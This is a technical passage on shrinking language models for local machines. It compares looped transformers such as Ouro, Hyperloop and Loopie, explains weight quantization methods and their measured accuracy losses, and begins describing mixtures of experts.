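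Ordinary training tends to push such a gate towards always using the last pass. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewarded it for spreading its probabilities across the passes, then trained it separately to continue only when another pass had lowered the loss. On the MMLU exam, Ouro scored about 66 percent with an average of 2.5 passes and about 67 percent with all four, so the gate saved over a third of the passes with little loss of accuracy.

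### From Universal Transformers to Huginn

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces looped transformers back to the Universal Transformer of 2019. ALBERT, a language model published soon afterwards, also reused weights across layers, mainly to reduce its parameter count. Zhu and colleagues report that interest faded as models grew larger and returned when developers wanted language models to use less memory.

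Huginn (2025) applied looping to a model with 3.5 billion parameters, using 32 passes. Its developers varied the number of passes during training, hoping users could later choose extra passes for hard problems. This has mostly not worked. Schwethelm and colleagues cite experiments with another looped model, Parcae, in which the benefit of extra passes levelled off at around the average number used in training.

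Huginn is also hard to compare fairly with ordinary models, because looping multiplies the training compute. A looped model that beats an ordinary one of the same size may do so only because it was trained with more compute. Gao and colleagues therefore argue that Huginn should be compared with an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters (3.5 billion times 32). That figure is too high, since Huginn loops only its middle block.

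### Ouro and its two- to threefold efficiency

Ouro is the most thoroughly documented attempt to make looping work at a useful scale. Zhu and colleagues, many of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and another with 2.6 billion in 48 layers, both on 7.7 trillion tokens. Each model runs its whole stack of layers four times. The researchers started with eight passes but cut the number to four because training became unstable.

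Zhu and colleagues claim that the two models match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most tests, a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency. The table shows some of their results for base models, before any training as assistants. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.4 | 62.5 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
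| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 48.6 | 37.3 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 71.0 | 53.5 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 25.8 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 66.5 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The claim holds for reasoning and mathematics but not quite for knowledge or programming. The smaller size also saves only memory, because with four passes the 1.4-billion-parameter model does more arithmetic per token than Qwen3 4B, and the 2.6-billion-parameter model does more than Qwen3 8B.

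Extra training compute does not explain Ouro's results. By the 6ND formula, counting each parameter once per pass, the smaller Ouro took about 3.6 × 10²³ operations to train. Qwen3 4B took about 8.6 × 10²³, because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Differences in training text are harder to rule out. The last stage of Ouro's base training included many questions with worked solutions, which may account for part of its large lead on MATH-500.

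That lead shrank after both teams trained their models to reason in writing. On AIME 2024, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 65.0 percent and Qwen3 4B scored 61.3 percent, while the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro scored 64.7 percent and Qwen3 8B scored 73.0 percent. On the science questions of GPQA, the two Ouro models trailed by 9.0 and 6.4 points behind the larger Qwen3 models they were supposed to match.

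A laptop owner can improve Ouro's performance by looping it more times, but only up to a limit set by training. The 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model's AIME 2024 score rose from 3.0 percent with one pass to 52.0 with two and 70.3 with three, then fell to 64.7 with four and 39.0 with eight.

### Better use of knowledge, but no more of it

Zhu and colleagues tested what the loops contribute by training small models on artificial tasks, where they could control exactly what there was to learn.

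Their first test measured how much knowledge a model could store. They invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a gender, birth date, university, major and employer. Because they had drawn these facts at random, they knew how many bits a model needed to store them. They then trained looped and ordinary models of 1 to 40 million parameters on the biographies and worked out how many bits each model had memorised. Both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter, so using the same weights four times did not let a model store more facts.

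The second test measured what models could do with knowledge. In one task, Mano, the model must evaluate nested arithmetic modulo 23 without writing intermediate steps. For example, "+ × 5 7 3" means 5 × 7 + 3, which is 38, or 15 modulo 23. The model needs only a few rules but must apply them repeatedly. The table gives accuracy on the longest expressions each model trained on.

| Model | Depth | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 | Up to 24 |
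|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 2 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 12 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, used once | 3 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, looped four times | 12 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 layers, looped twice | 12 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 separate layers | 12 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The looped models far outperform ordinary models with the same number of layers. On the hardest expressions, three layers looped four times also beat 12 separate layers, scoring 92.2 percent against 34.8 percent with a quarter of the layers and the same amount of computation. A separate experiment used questions that require following a chain of facts, such as who is the teacher of a given person's instructor. Looped models learned to answer three-step questions from fewer examples than ordinary models did.

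Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because a looped model has to learn a rule only once. In an ordinary model, a calculation in layer 5 can't use a fact stored in layer 10, and training may have to teach the same operation to several layers separately. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, a looped model can find out whether two points in a network are connected in a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. Each pass can join two known paths into one twice as long, so a path of 16 links takes about four passes. The proof uses a different form of attention from Ouro's, and they say that it does not by itself explain Ouro's scores.

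Experiments on tiny models with invented facts are only a rough guide to how a useful assistant would behave, but Ouro's results on MMLU are consistent with them. Extra passes helped Ouro more in reasoning-heavy subjects than in knowledge-heavy ones. If larger models also store about 2 bits per parameter, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro can hold about 2.8 billion bits of facts, however many times it loops, while a 4-billion-parameter model can hold about 8 billion.

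### How many parameters a loop is worth

The comparisons between Ouro and Qwen3 mix looping with many other differences. Schwethelm and colleagues isolated it by training 116 models on the same text, with 1, 2, 4 or 8 passes through the shared block. All the models had a depth of 20 layers, so at a given width they did almost the same arithmetic per token but stored different numbers of weights. The researchers then added looping to the scaling law:

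L = E + A/(N_once + R^φ × N_loop)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_loop is the number in the shared block, and R is the number of passes through that block. The exponent φ measures the value of looping. Repeating a block would be as good as adding new blocks if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0.

The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95 percent interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Three passes therefore multiply the value of a block by 3^0.46, or about 1.66. In the example with 4 layers looped three times, the model stores 4 layers, takes as long to run as a 12-layer model and performs like one with 6.6 layers. Schwethelm and colleagues give a similar calculation for a complete model. With 410 million parameters and four loops, it performs like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.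 It uses 29 percent less memory than the 580-million-parameter model, which is far from the two- to threefold gain claimed for Ouro.

Part of the discrepancy comes from the design, since Ouro loops all its layers and this model loops only some. But even with every layer looped four times, φ = 0.46 would make 1.4 billion parameters equivalent to only about 2.6 billion. The rest may come from differences in what the two papers measure. Loss is averaged over all kinds of text, including text that depends on recalled facts, while Ouro's best results are on reasoning tests. Schwethelm and colleagues could not settle this, because their models showed no consistent differences on mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks. The models were small, and the largest pair they compared used about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of Ouro's training compute.

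The exponent also depends on how the model is built and trained. Adding hyper-connections, which carry several parallel copies of the hidden state from one pass to the next and mix them, raised it to 0.65. A common shortcut that computes corrections only for the last few passes reduced it to 0.38. The shortcut still lowered the loss because it left compute for more training text, so an improvement in a looped model may not come from its loops.

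More passes bring diminishing returns, and there may be a ceiling. R^0.46 grows without limit, but *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) proposes a formula in which the parameters gained by looping approach a fixed multiple of those in the shared block. The paper fits the formula on models with up to eight passes and tests it on models with 16, so the ceiling is an extrapolation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) also describes gains that run out after a few loops. In *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026), looping the layers of a small mixture-of-experts model three times without added techniques made it worse at predicting text, despite tripling the layer computations.

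### Designs that get more out of each pass

The most promising design for small machines builds on hyper-connections. Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026), in *Hyperloop Transformers*, put about a quarter of the parameters in the input layers, a quarter in the output layers and half in a middle block that the model uses three times. Four parallel hidden states carry information between passes, and the model mixes them only once per pass, so the hyper-connections add at most a few hundred thousand parameters. In their smallest model, the middle block has four layers, with two layers on either side.

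The table gives the results for the paper's largest models, which are all 38 layers deep and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8.6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity at 16 bits | Perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.02 billion | 8.60 | 8.71 |
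| Plain looped transformer | 0.99 billion | 8.68 | 8.97 |
| Hyperloop | 0.99 billion | 8.49 | 8.59 |

Hyperloop predicts text slightly better than an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, and it keeps that advantage at 4 bits. An ordinary model at 16 bits takes about 4.0 GB, while a Hyperloop model at 4 bits takes about 0.5 GB and has practically the same perplexity. Quantization reduces the size by a factor of four and looping by a factor of two, so the savings multiply here, as the optimistic argument assumes. Quantization degrades the plain looped model more, so this result depends on the design.

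However, developers train small models on much more text than Zeitoun and colleagues used. When they trained their smallest models on 100 billion tokens instead of 12.5 billion, Hyperloop lost its lead, with a perplexity of 12.19 compared with 12.15 for the ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model with 43 percent fewer parameters is still useful. But even the longer training run used only about 400 tokens per parameter of the ordinary model, compared with about 9,000 for Qwen3 4B. If the trend continues, looping will save less memory in the heavily over-trained models that people run at home.

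*LoopMTP* (Shomali, Frey and colleagues, 2026) addresses two other weaknesses: later passes can overwrite a correct answer or repeat the work of earlier passes. It gives each pass after the first a different target. The second pass is meant to bring the hidden state closer to the token two steps ahead in the text, the third to the token three steps ahead, and so on. A gate then combines the results of all passes instead of keeping only the last.

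A LoopMTP model with 260 million parameters averaged 50.0 percent on seven general tests when it used nine passes, compared with 46.3 percent for an ordinary model with 266 million. With three passes it averaged 48.5 percent, so the other six added only 1.5 points. Shomali and colleagues also tested LoopFormer, an earlier design that trains a model to give consistent results at different numbers of passes, so that users can choose how much computation to use. It averaged 47.9 percent with five passes and 40.9 percent with seven. LoopFormer was unstable in training, even though they reported the best of 12 configurations for each number of passes. All these models trained on just 6.8 billion tokens, and the nine-pass model does about nine times as much layer computation as the ordinary one, so the results are more useful for comparing ways to loop than for deciding whether to loop at all.

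Loops have been found to help models use knowledge but not store it. To make up for this, Frey and colleagues combine adaptive loops with added memory in a 2026 paper subtitled *Think harder or know more?* Stored facts still take up space, though, so a memory bank offsets some of the space saved by reusing weights.

### Loopie and the equal-compute test

Gao and colleagues, at IQuest Research, set out to show that looped models do better than ordinary ones given the same training budget. Their two Loopie models are mixtures of experts. The larger has 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and the smaller has 6 billion, with 0.6 billion active. While Ouro runs through all its layers before starting again, Loopie applies each layer twice in a row before moving to the next. Loopie's order did slightly worse at first but overtook the usual one after about 1.2 trillion tokens of training.

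For their main comparison, Gao and colleagues trained their own version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an ordinary mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and a looped model that replaced its 48 layers with 27 wider ones, each used twice. Storing fewer layers takes less memory during training, so each processor could handle twice as much text at once and work more efficiently. The looped model took the same time per training step, and its average score on eight tests overtook the ordinary model's after about 600 billion tokens. The looped model also did better in all four comparisons between smaller models.

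This is an advantage for a developer with a fixed amount of time on a given cluster. But Loopie does about 1.42 times as much layer arithmetic per token as the ordinary model, so "the same compute" here means the same time, not the same number of operations. This difference at least partly reconciles the result with Schwethelm and colleagues' finding that looped models perform worse than ordinary models when both do the same amount of arithmetic. The larger batches speed up training but don't help one person generating one answer on a laptop. Loopie does save that person memory, since at 4 bits it takes about 10 GB and the ordinary model takes 15 GB.

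The finished Loopie models are strong at competition mathematics. The table compares the larger one with ordinary mixture-of-experts models that also fit on a consumer graphics card when quantized to 4 bits.

| Test | Loopie 20B | Qwen3 30B | Nemotron Cascade 2 30B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.5 | 81.2 | 88.6 | 70.0 |
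| MMLU | 81.3 | 85.8 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 97.0 | 79.9 | 92.1 |

The comparison shows that Loopie belongs among the good models of its size. It includes no frontier model, although Gao and colleagues call the result frontier-level reasoning. They pre-trained Loopie on 3.5 trillion tokens of text, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3, but then added 2 trillion tokens of worked problems and instructions before reinforcement learning.

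The smaller Loopie may be the more important one for local use. It takes about 3 GB at 4 bits per weight, which fits on a phone, and it scored 80.4 percent on AIME 2024, about the same as DeepSeek's much larger R1. Gao and colleagues did not give an ordinary model the same later training, so it is unclear how much of the score is due to looping. On MMLU and HumanEval, the smaller Loopie trails the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro.

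### Tiny puzzle solvers

The boldest claims about looping come from work on two very small systems that are not general language models. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has a high-level and a low-level module that each run repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces them with a single tiny network. Both solve puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, which tests whether a solver can work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

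Gao and colleagues cite several analyses showing that scores on such puzzles depend heavily on how the network is trained and tested. Developers may train on altered copies of the puzzles, take a majority vote over many attempts, or adapt the network to the test puzzles. A high ARC-AGI score therefore does not show how well a few million parameters can reason on their own.

Like the Mano experiment, these systems support the idea that looping suits problems with few rules and many steps. They give no reason to think that a network of this size could write a program or explain a contract, because those tasks require language and a great deal of knowledge, which more loops do not supply.

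### Memory against speed on a local machine

Papers on looping reach different conclusions largely because they hold different things equal when comparing models. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate how this choice affects running a model. They start from an ordinary model with about 1.1 billion parameters and 20 layers, and compare two ways of looping it four times. One version has the same depth but stores fewer layers, while the other has the same number of parameters but is deeper. All figures are for 16-bit numbers.

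| Model | Weights | Operations per token, short text | Cache at 4,000 tokens | Cache at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.55 GB | 3.1 billion | 0.71 GB | 2.85 GB |
| Looped, same depth | 1.21 GB | 3.2 billion | 0.71 GB | 2.85 GB |
| Looped, same parameters | 2.57 GB | 10.4 billion | 2.42 GB | 9.70 GB |

A looped model with the same depth as an ordinary model uses less memory and is almost as fast, but it is weaker. One with the same number of parameters is stronger than the ordinary model but slower, and its cache can take up more memory than its weights. With a context of 16,000 tokens, this small model would need more than the 12 GB of memory in an iPhone 18 Pro.

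Zhu and colleagues partly solved the cache problem by keeping only the results of Ouro's last pass while it generated text. This shrank the cache to a quarter of its size and lowered the MATH-500 score only from 82.4 to 80.4 percent. Keeping only the first pass's results lowered the score to 8.4 percent. The model still had to build separate caches for all four passes while reading the user's prompt, because sharing them lowered its score on a test of school mathematics by more than 10 points.

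The speed lost to looping is harder to recover. Running a dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with four passes through all its layers reduces the maximum speed on an RTX 5090 from 133 tokens per second to 33, which is still comfortable. On a Mac mini with the M6 chip, the maximum falls from 13 to about 3. On a phone with a 4-billion-parameter model, it would fall from about 57 to 14, so an answer that takes 10,000 tokens of written reasoning would need about 12 minutes instead of 3. A developer therefore has to show that another pass is worth more than spending the same time on longer reasoning.

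One way to reduce the extra time looping takes is to stop early, as Ouro's gate does. Another is to train with loops but run the model without them. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) reports that a model trained with two loops predicted text about as well with one pass as with two. If that also holds for larger models and on reasoning tests, the second method would remove most of the extra time.

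For the owner of a local machine, comparing looped and ordinary models at equal parameter counts matters more than comparing them at equal training compute, since somebody else pays for the training. The model must also run at an acceptable speed. Looping makes most sense on a graphics card, which has little memory but can read it quickly. A laptop with 128 GB of slower memory is better off with a large mixture of experts. Training compute still matters indirectly, because developers are unlikely to release looped models if the same compute would produce a better ordinary model.

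Unlike most efficiency techniques, looping helps small machines more than data centres. Zeitoun and colleagues point out that memory is relatively abundant in the cloud, where speed is the main concern, so frontier developers have less reason to accept slower models in exchange for fewer weights. Looping is therefore one of the few techniques that could narrow the gap between small local models and the current frontier, at least in reasoning.

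How far looping can narrow the gap between local and frontier models is limited by how much memory it saves. The earlier example, which shrank a trillion-parameter model to 31 GB, assumed that looping would cut memory by a factor of four. Schwethelm and colleagues measured a factor of about 1.4, Hyperloop reaches about 2 with moderate training, and only Ouro's comparisons with other companies' models suggest as much as 3. With a factor of two, the model would take 62 GB, nearly twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

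## Fitting more parameters into a machine's memory

Developers can also fit a model like the 62 GB one in the trillion-parameter example onto a local machine by storing each weight in fewer than 4 bits, or by designing the model to use only a few of its weights for each token and keeping the rest in slower memory.

### Rounding a group of weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, give the standard procedure for b bits per weight:

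1. Group: the software takes a set of neighbouring weights, typically 32 to 128 of them.
2. Choose a scale: it finds the smallest and largest weight in the group and divides the range between them into equal steps of size s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).
3. Round: it divides each weight by s, rounds the result to a whole number and adds an offset z = round(−min / s). The file stores the resulting number q, which lies between 0 and 2^b − 1.
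4. Restore: when the model runs, the processor computes s × (q − z) and uses that in place of the original weight.

For example, a group of eight weights might range from −0.31 to 0.44. At 4 bits there are 16 levels, so the step is 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 and the offset is 6. At 2 bits there are only four levels, so the step is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25 and the offset is 1.

| Original weight | Stored at 4 bits | Restored | Stored at 2 bits | Restored |
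|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.25 |
| −0.17 | 3 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.25 |
| −0.08 | 4 | −0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.02 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.44 | 15 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.50 |

At 4 bits, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.02, but at 2 bits it turns half of them into zero. The groups have to be small because one unusually large weight increases the rounding step for every weight in its group. If the largest weight here were 3 instead of 0.44, the 4-bit step would grow from 0.05 to 0.22.

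Each group also needs its own scale and offset. If the two take 20 bits, they add about 0.16 bits per weight in groups of 128 and about 0.6 in groups of 32. Some parts of a model often stay at higher precision. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that going from 16 to 4 bits cut the size of their models by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 4. At that ratio, the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB instead of 13.5 GB, which still leaves half of an RTX 5090's memory for the cache.

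Fewer bytes per weight also raise the speed ceiling. The table applies the bandwidth formula to the same model, without the overhead.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Ceiling on an RTX 5090 (tokens/s) | Ceiling on a MacBook Pro, M5 Max (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | does not fit | 11 |
| 8 | 27 GB | 66 | 23 |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 133 | 45 |
| 3 | 10.1 GB | 177 | 61 |
| 2 | 6.8 GB | 265 | 91 |

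Actual speed rises less than the ceiling, partly because restoring the weights takes time. The documentation of Colibrì, a program for running large models at home, lists a dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 2.1 tokens per second with 8-bit weights and 3.45 with 4-bit weights on a server processor. It also lists results for Inkling-2-Mini, a mixture of experts that combines this section's methods with looping by running its middle layers three times. Going from 4 bits to 2 halved that model's size but raised its speed on a 24 GB graphics card only from 41 to 46 tokens per second.

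### Rounding after training or during it

Most local models get their low-bit weights after training. Simple rounding works tolerably at 4 bits, but better methods account for how much each weight affects a layer's output. GPTQ, one of the most common, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to change the layer's output as little as possible. AWQ, also popular, rescales the most influential weights so that rounding distorts them less. Both need only a few hundred text samples, called calibration data, to determine which weights matter.

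The choice of calibration samples can greatly affect a quantized model's accuracy. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, rounded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 3 bits with GPTQ. Its average accuracy was 28 percent when they calibrated on Wikipedia text and 65 percent when they calibrated on the original model's own mathematical reasoning.

Quantization-aware training rounds a model's weights during training so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. At each step, the training program makes a prediction with the rounded weights and calculates corrections. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so rounding has no useful slope for calculating the corrections. The program therefore calculates them as if the rounding had not happened and applies them to a precise copy of the weights.

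Quantization-aware training gives better results than rounding a model's weights after training, but it needs far more memory. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that full quantization-aware training takes 112 GB, compared with 2 to 4 GB for rounding afterwards. In Lian and colleagues' test at 3 bits, it raised accuracy from 65 to 68 percent, compared with 73 percent for the original model.

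A newer method, which borrows from on-policy distillation, trains the rounded model on text it generated itself. *Right On Q* (2026) reports that 3-bit Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained this way, scored within four points of their full-precision versions on average across nine tests.

Developers can also train models whose weights take only three values, or two, the fewest that can store information. Binary weights take 1 bit each, and ternary weights, which are −1, 0 or 1 multiplied by a scale factor, take about 1.58 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3). A 27-billion-parameter model would need about 3.4 GB with binary weights or 5.3 GB with ternary weights, little enough for a phone.

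*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers had already trained both kinds at scale. Recent evidence is limited. *Ternary Mamba* (2026) trained a small, non-transformer ternary model, whose perplexity fell from 21.67 to 20.65 as training grew from 102 to 307 million tokens. The paper suggests that the model could match a 16-bit version after 1 to 10 billion tokens, but this estimate is extrapolated from four data points.

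### Scaling laws for precision

Kumar and colleagues were among the first to add precision to the scaling law. They trained 465 models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, and found that training with weights of P bits has the same effect as using fewer parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

N_eff is the effective number of parameters and γ is a fitted constant. If γ were 2.5, a value invented for this example, training at 4 bits would leave 80 percent of the parameters effective, and training at 2 bits would leave 55 percent. Since twice as many 2-bit weights fit in the same memory, the 2-bit model would have about 38 percent more effective parameters than the 4-bit model. A 1-bit model would have four times as many weights as the 4-bit model, but only about 65 percent more effective parameters. Kumar and colleagues trained only at 3 bits and above, but their formula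 gives diminishing returns from lowering precision whatever the value of γ.

They fitted a second formula for rounding after training, in which D is the number of training tokens:

increase in loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

The fitted exponents a and b are similar, so the damage from rounding depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, which makes a given rounding error more harmful. Beyond some point, more training text makes the rounded model worse. This would hurt local models, because their developers rely on heavy over-training. Over-training and rounding would both be using the same spare capacity in the weights, and that overlap weakens the optimistic argument.

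*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern in over 1,500 rounded versions of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 206 billion tokens. Its fitted formula is

increase in loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

The formula predicts that rounding Qwen3 4B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, to 4 bits would raise its loss by about 0.74. That would cut the typical probability of the correct token by more than half and leave the model close to useless. Yet when Lian and colleagues rounded a reasoning version of this model to 4 bits with GPTQ, its average on six reasoning tests fell only from 72.5 to 71.6 percent. The formula may describe the models it was fitted to, but it clearly fails for a model trained on 175 times as much text.

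Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the earlier studies mistook an effect of the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights, for an effect of data. They tracked the rounding error through the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error stayed nearly flat for about 10 trillion tokens and rose sharply only near the end, when the developers reduced the learning rate. They also trained small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens and found similar errors at every length. If they are right, developers can reduce the damage by changing the training schedule or by averaging the weights of several training runs.

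The dispute is not fully settled. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that 4-bit error still grows with the number of training tokens when the rounding is part of training, though it tested only models with up to about a billion parameters. The finding that small models usually lose more than large ones has held up well. Qwen3's 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions were trained on the same dataset, so the smaller one had far more training text per parameter. At 3 bits with GPTQ, the smaller model lost 5.4 points on the reasoning tests, compared with 0.1 for the larger one.

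### Measured losses at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Rounding a model's parameters to 8 bits barely reduces its performance. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent Gemma and Qwen models on customer-service tasks and found no significant loss at 8 bits. At 4 bits and below, the damage depends on the task. The table gives Lian and colleagues' results for GPTQ.

| Measure | Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
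|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six reasoning tests (%) | Qwen3 4B | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| | Qwen3 30B | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | Qwen3 4B | 76.7 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| | Qwen3 30B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Using tools over several turns (%) | Qwen3 4B | 52.1 | 50.9 | 31.4 |
| | Qwen3 30B | 55.9 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| Change in length of reasoning | Qwen3 4B | – | +12% | +49% |
| | Qwen3 30B | – | +4% | +19% |

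Differences of a point or two mean little, since most of the reasoning tests had only 100 questions and AIME has 30. The drop in tool use at 3 bits is much too large to be noise. The quantization method also matters more at 3 bits, where the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning average fell to 45.7 percent with AWQ.

The last two rows show a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure. Rounded models often write longer reasoning, with more repetition and needless checking, even when they reach the right answer. In theory, a 3-bit model generates each token a third faster than a 4-bit one. But the 4-billion-parameter model wrote about a third more tokens at 3 bits than at 4, so the user would save no time. Even rounding to 4 bits can fail to save time. One 4-bit version of the model took 292 seconds to finish a reasoning test that the 16-bit version finished in 285.

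Rounding a model's parameters can reduce its accuracy more on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) tested five models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy held up well at every length at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it tended to fall as the input grew, with larger losses in languages other than English. This matters for a laptop assistant reading a long document or a whole programming project.

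Lower precision can cause errors in agent tasks that barely affect the final score. Jang and colleagues ran the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on telecom support tasks 456 times at each precision. Its success rate fell only from 66.7 percent at 16 bits to 65.4 percent at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a nonexistent tool rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The test allows ten failed calls per task, so the model could usually recover, but an agent that sends emails or deletes files might not get that many tries. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks completed with at most two failures, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 percentage points.

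The 16-bit model already made almost all of these mistakes, but less often. Qwen 3.6 rarely named a wrong tool at 16 bits, and rounding did not make it significantly worse. A local user can therefore learn something about the risk of rounding from how often the original model fails.

Other studies of agents also find small changes in scores alongside larger changes in behaviour. Mehboob and colleagues gave programming problems to four models that could run their code and revise it, and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. The largest drop was about 3 points, for a 32-billion-parameter model. But the number of problems their 7-billion-parameter model solved without testing its code fell from 17 to none, while the number it solved with testing rose from 10 to 25. Performance may fall further outside benchmarks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction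 Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit rounding lowered performance by 1 to 3 percent on tool use but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026), Ellis, who used Qwen models in a small software company, reports that endless loops and invented facts appear most when people compress the models to fit a consumer graphics card.

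### The drop at 2 bits and the floor below it

Ordinary rounding fails at 2 bits. Sukthanker and colleagues found that models which scored 71 to 73 percent on question-answering tests at 16 bits fell to about 29 percent at 2 bits, the level of random guessing. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), which tested tool use in Polish, also found the drop at 2 bits. A 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well from 8 bits down to 3, and letting it retry malformed steps affected its performance more than the precision did. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models at 2 bits tend to repeat themselves until they run out of tokens. The effect was strong in Qwen3 8B and mild in Qwen3 32B.

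Sukthanker and colleagues recovered most of the loss by rounding several weights together. Their method stores a learned list of patterns, called a codebook, and replaces each group of weights with the closest pattern's number in the list. With eight weights at 2 bits each, that number has 16 bits, enough to choose among 65,536 patterns. After they briefly trained the codebook, the models scored 63 to 68 percent.

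Tasks that require writing out reasoning or code remained harder. Even with codebooks, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini kept only 51 percent of its original score on these tasks and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62 percent, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture of experts kept its full score. At 2 bits, the Qwen3 model's weights take about 7.6 GB. Very low precision is therefore more useful for fitting a mid-sized model into a phone than for shrinking a small one.

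Better rounding can reduce error only a little further. If the weights follow a bell curve, information theory limits the average squared error at R bits per weight to at least 2^(−2R) of the weights' variance. That is 0.4 percent at 4 bits, 6.25 percent at 2 bits and 25 percent at 1 bit. On the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bits, Sukthanker and colleagues measured 11.8 percent for the best grid that rounds each weight separately and 8.0 percent for codebooks that round eight weights together, compared with the minimum of 6.25 percent. Training with rounding in the loop can get around this limit because it finds different weights that suit the grid instead of approximating the old ones.

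Quantization also can't give a small model the capacity of a larger one, because it reduces the bytes per parameter, not the number of parameters. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts memory use by a factor of four, and going from 4 bits to 1 could cut it by at most another factor of four. Most local models already use 4 bits, as the trillion-parameter example assumed. At 2 bits, the example's 62 GB would shrink to 31 GB, which barely fits on an RTX 5090 and leaves almost no room for the cache. Developers can make this saving only once, while frontier models keep improving.

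### Reading only the experts a token needs

Mixtures of experts leave the weights as they are and reduce how many of them the machine reads. In most layers, the developer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small network called a router. For each token, the layer then works as follows:

1. The router gives every expert a score, based on the token's hidden state.
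2. The software runs only the few experts with the highest scores.
3. The layer combines their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

The next layer has its own router and experts, and the next token may need different experts. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 256 experts in each of 75 layers and uses 8 of them per token, according to *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*. LMSYS (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 10 of 512.

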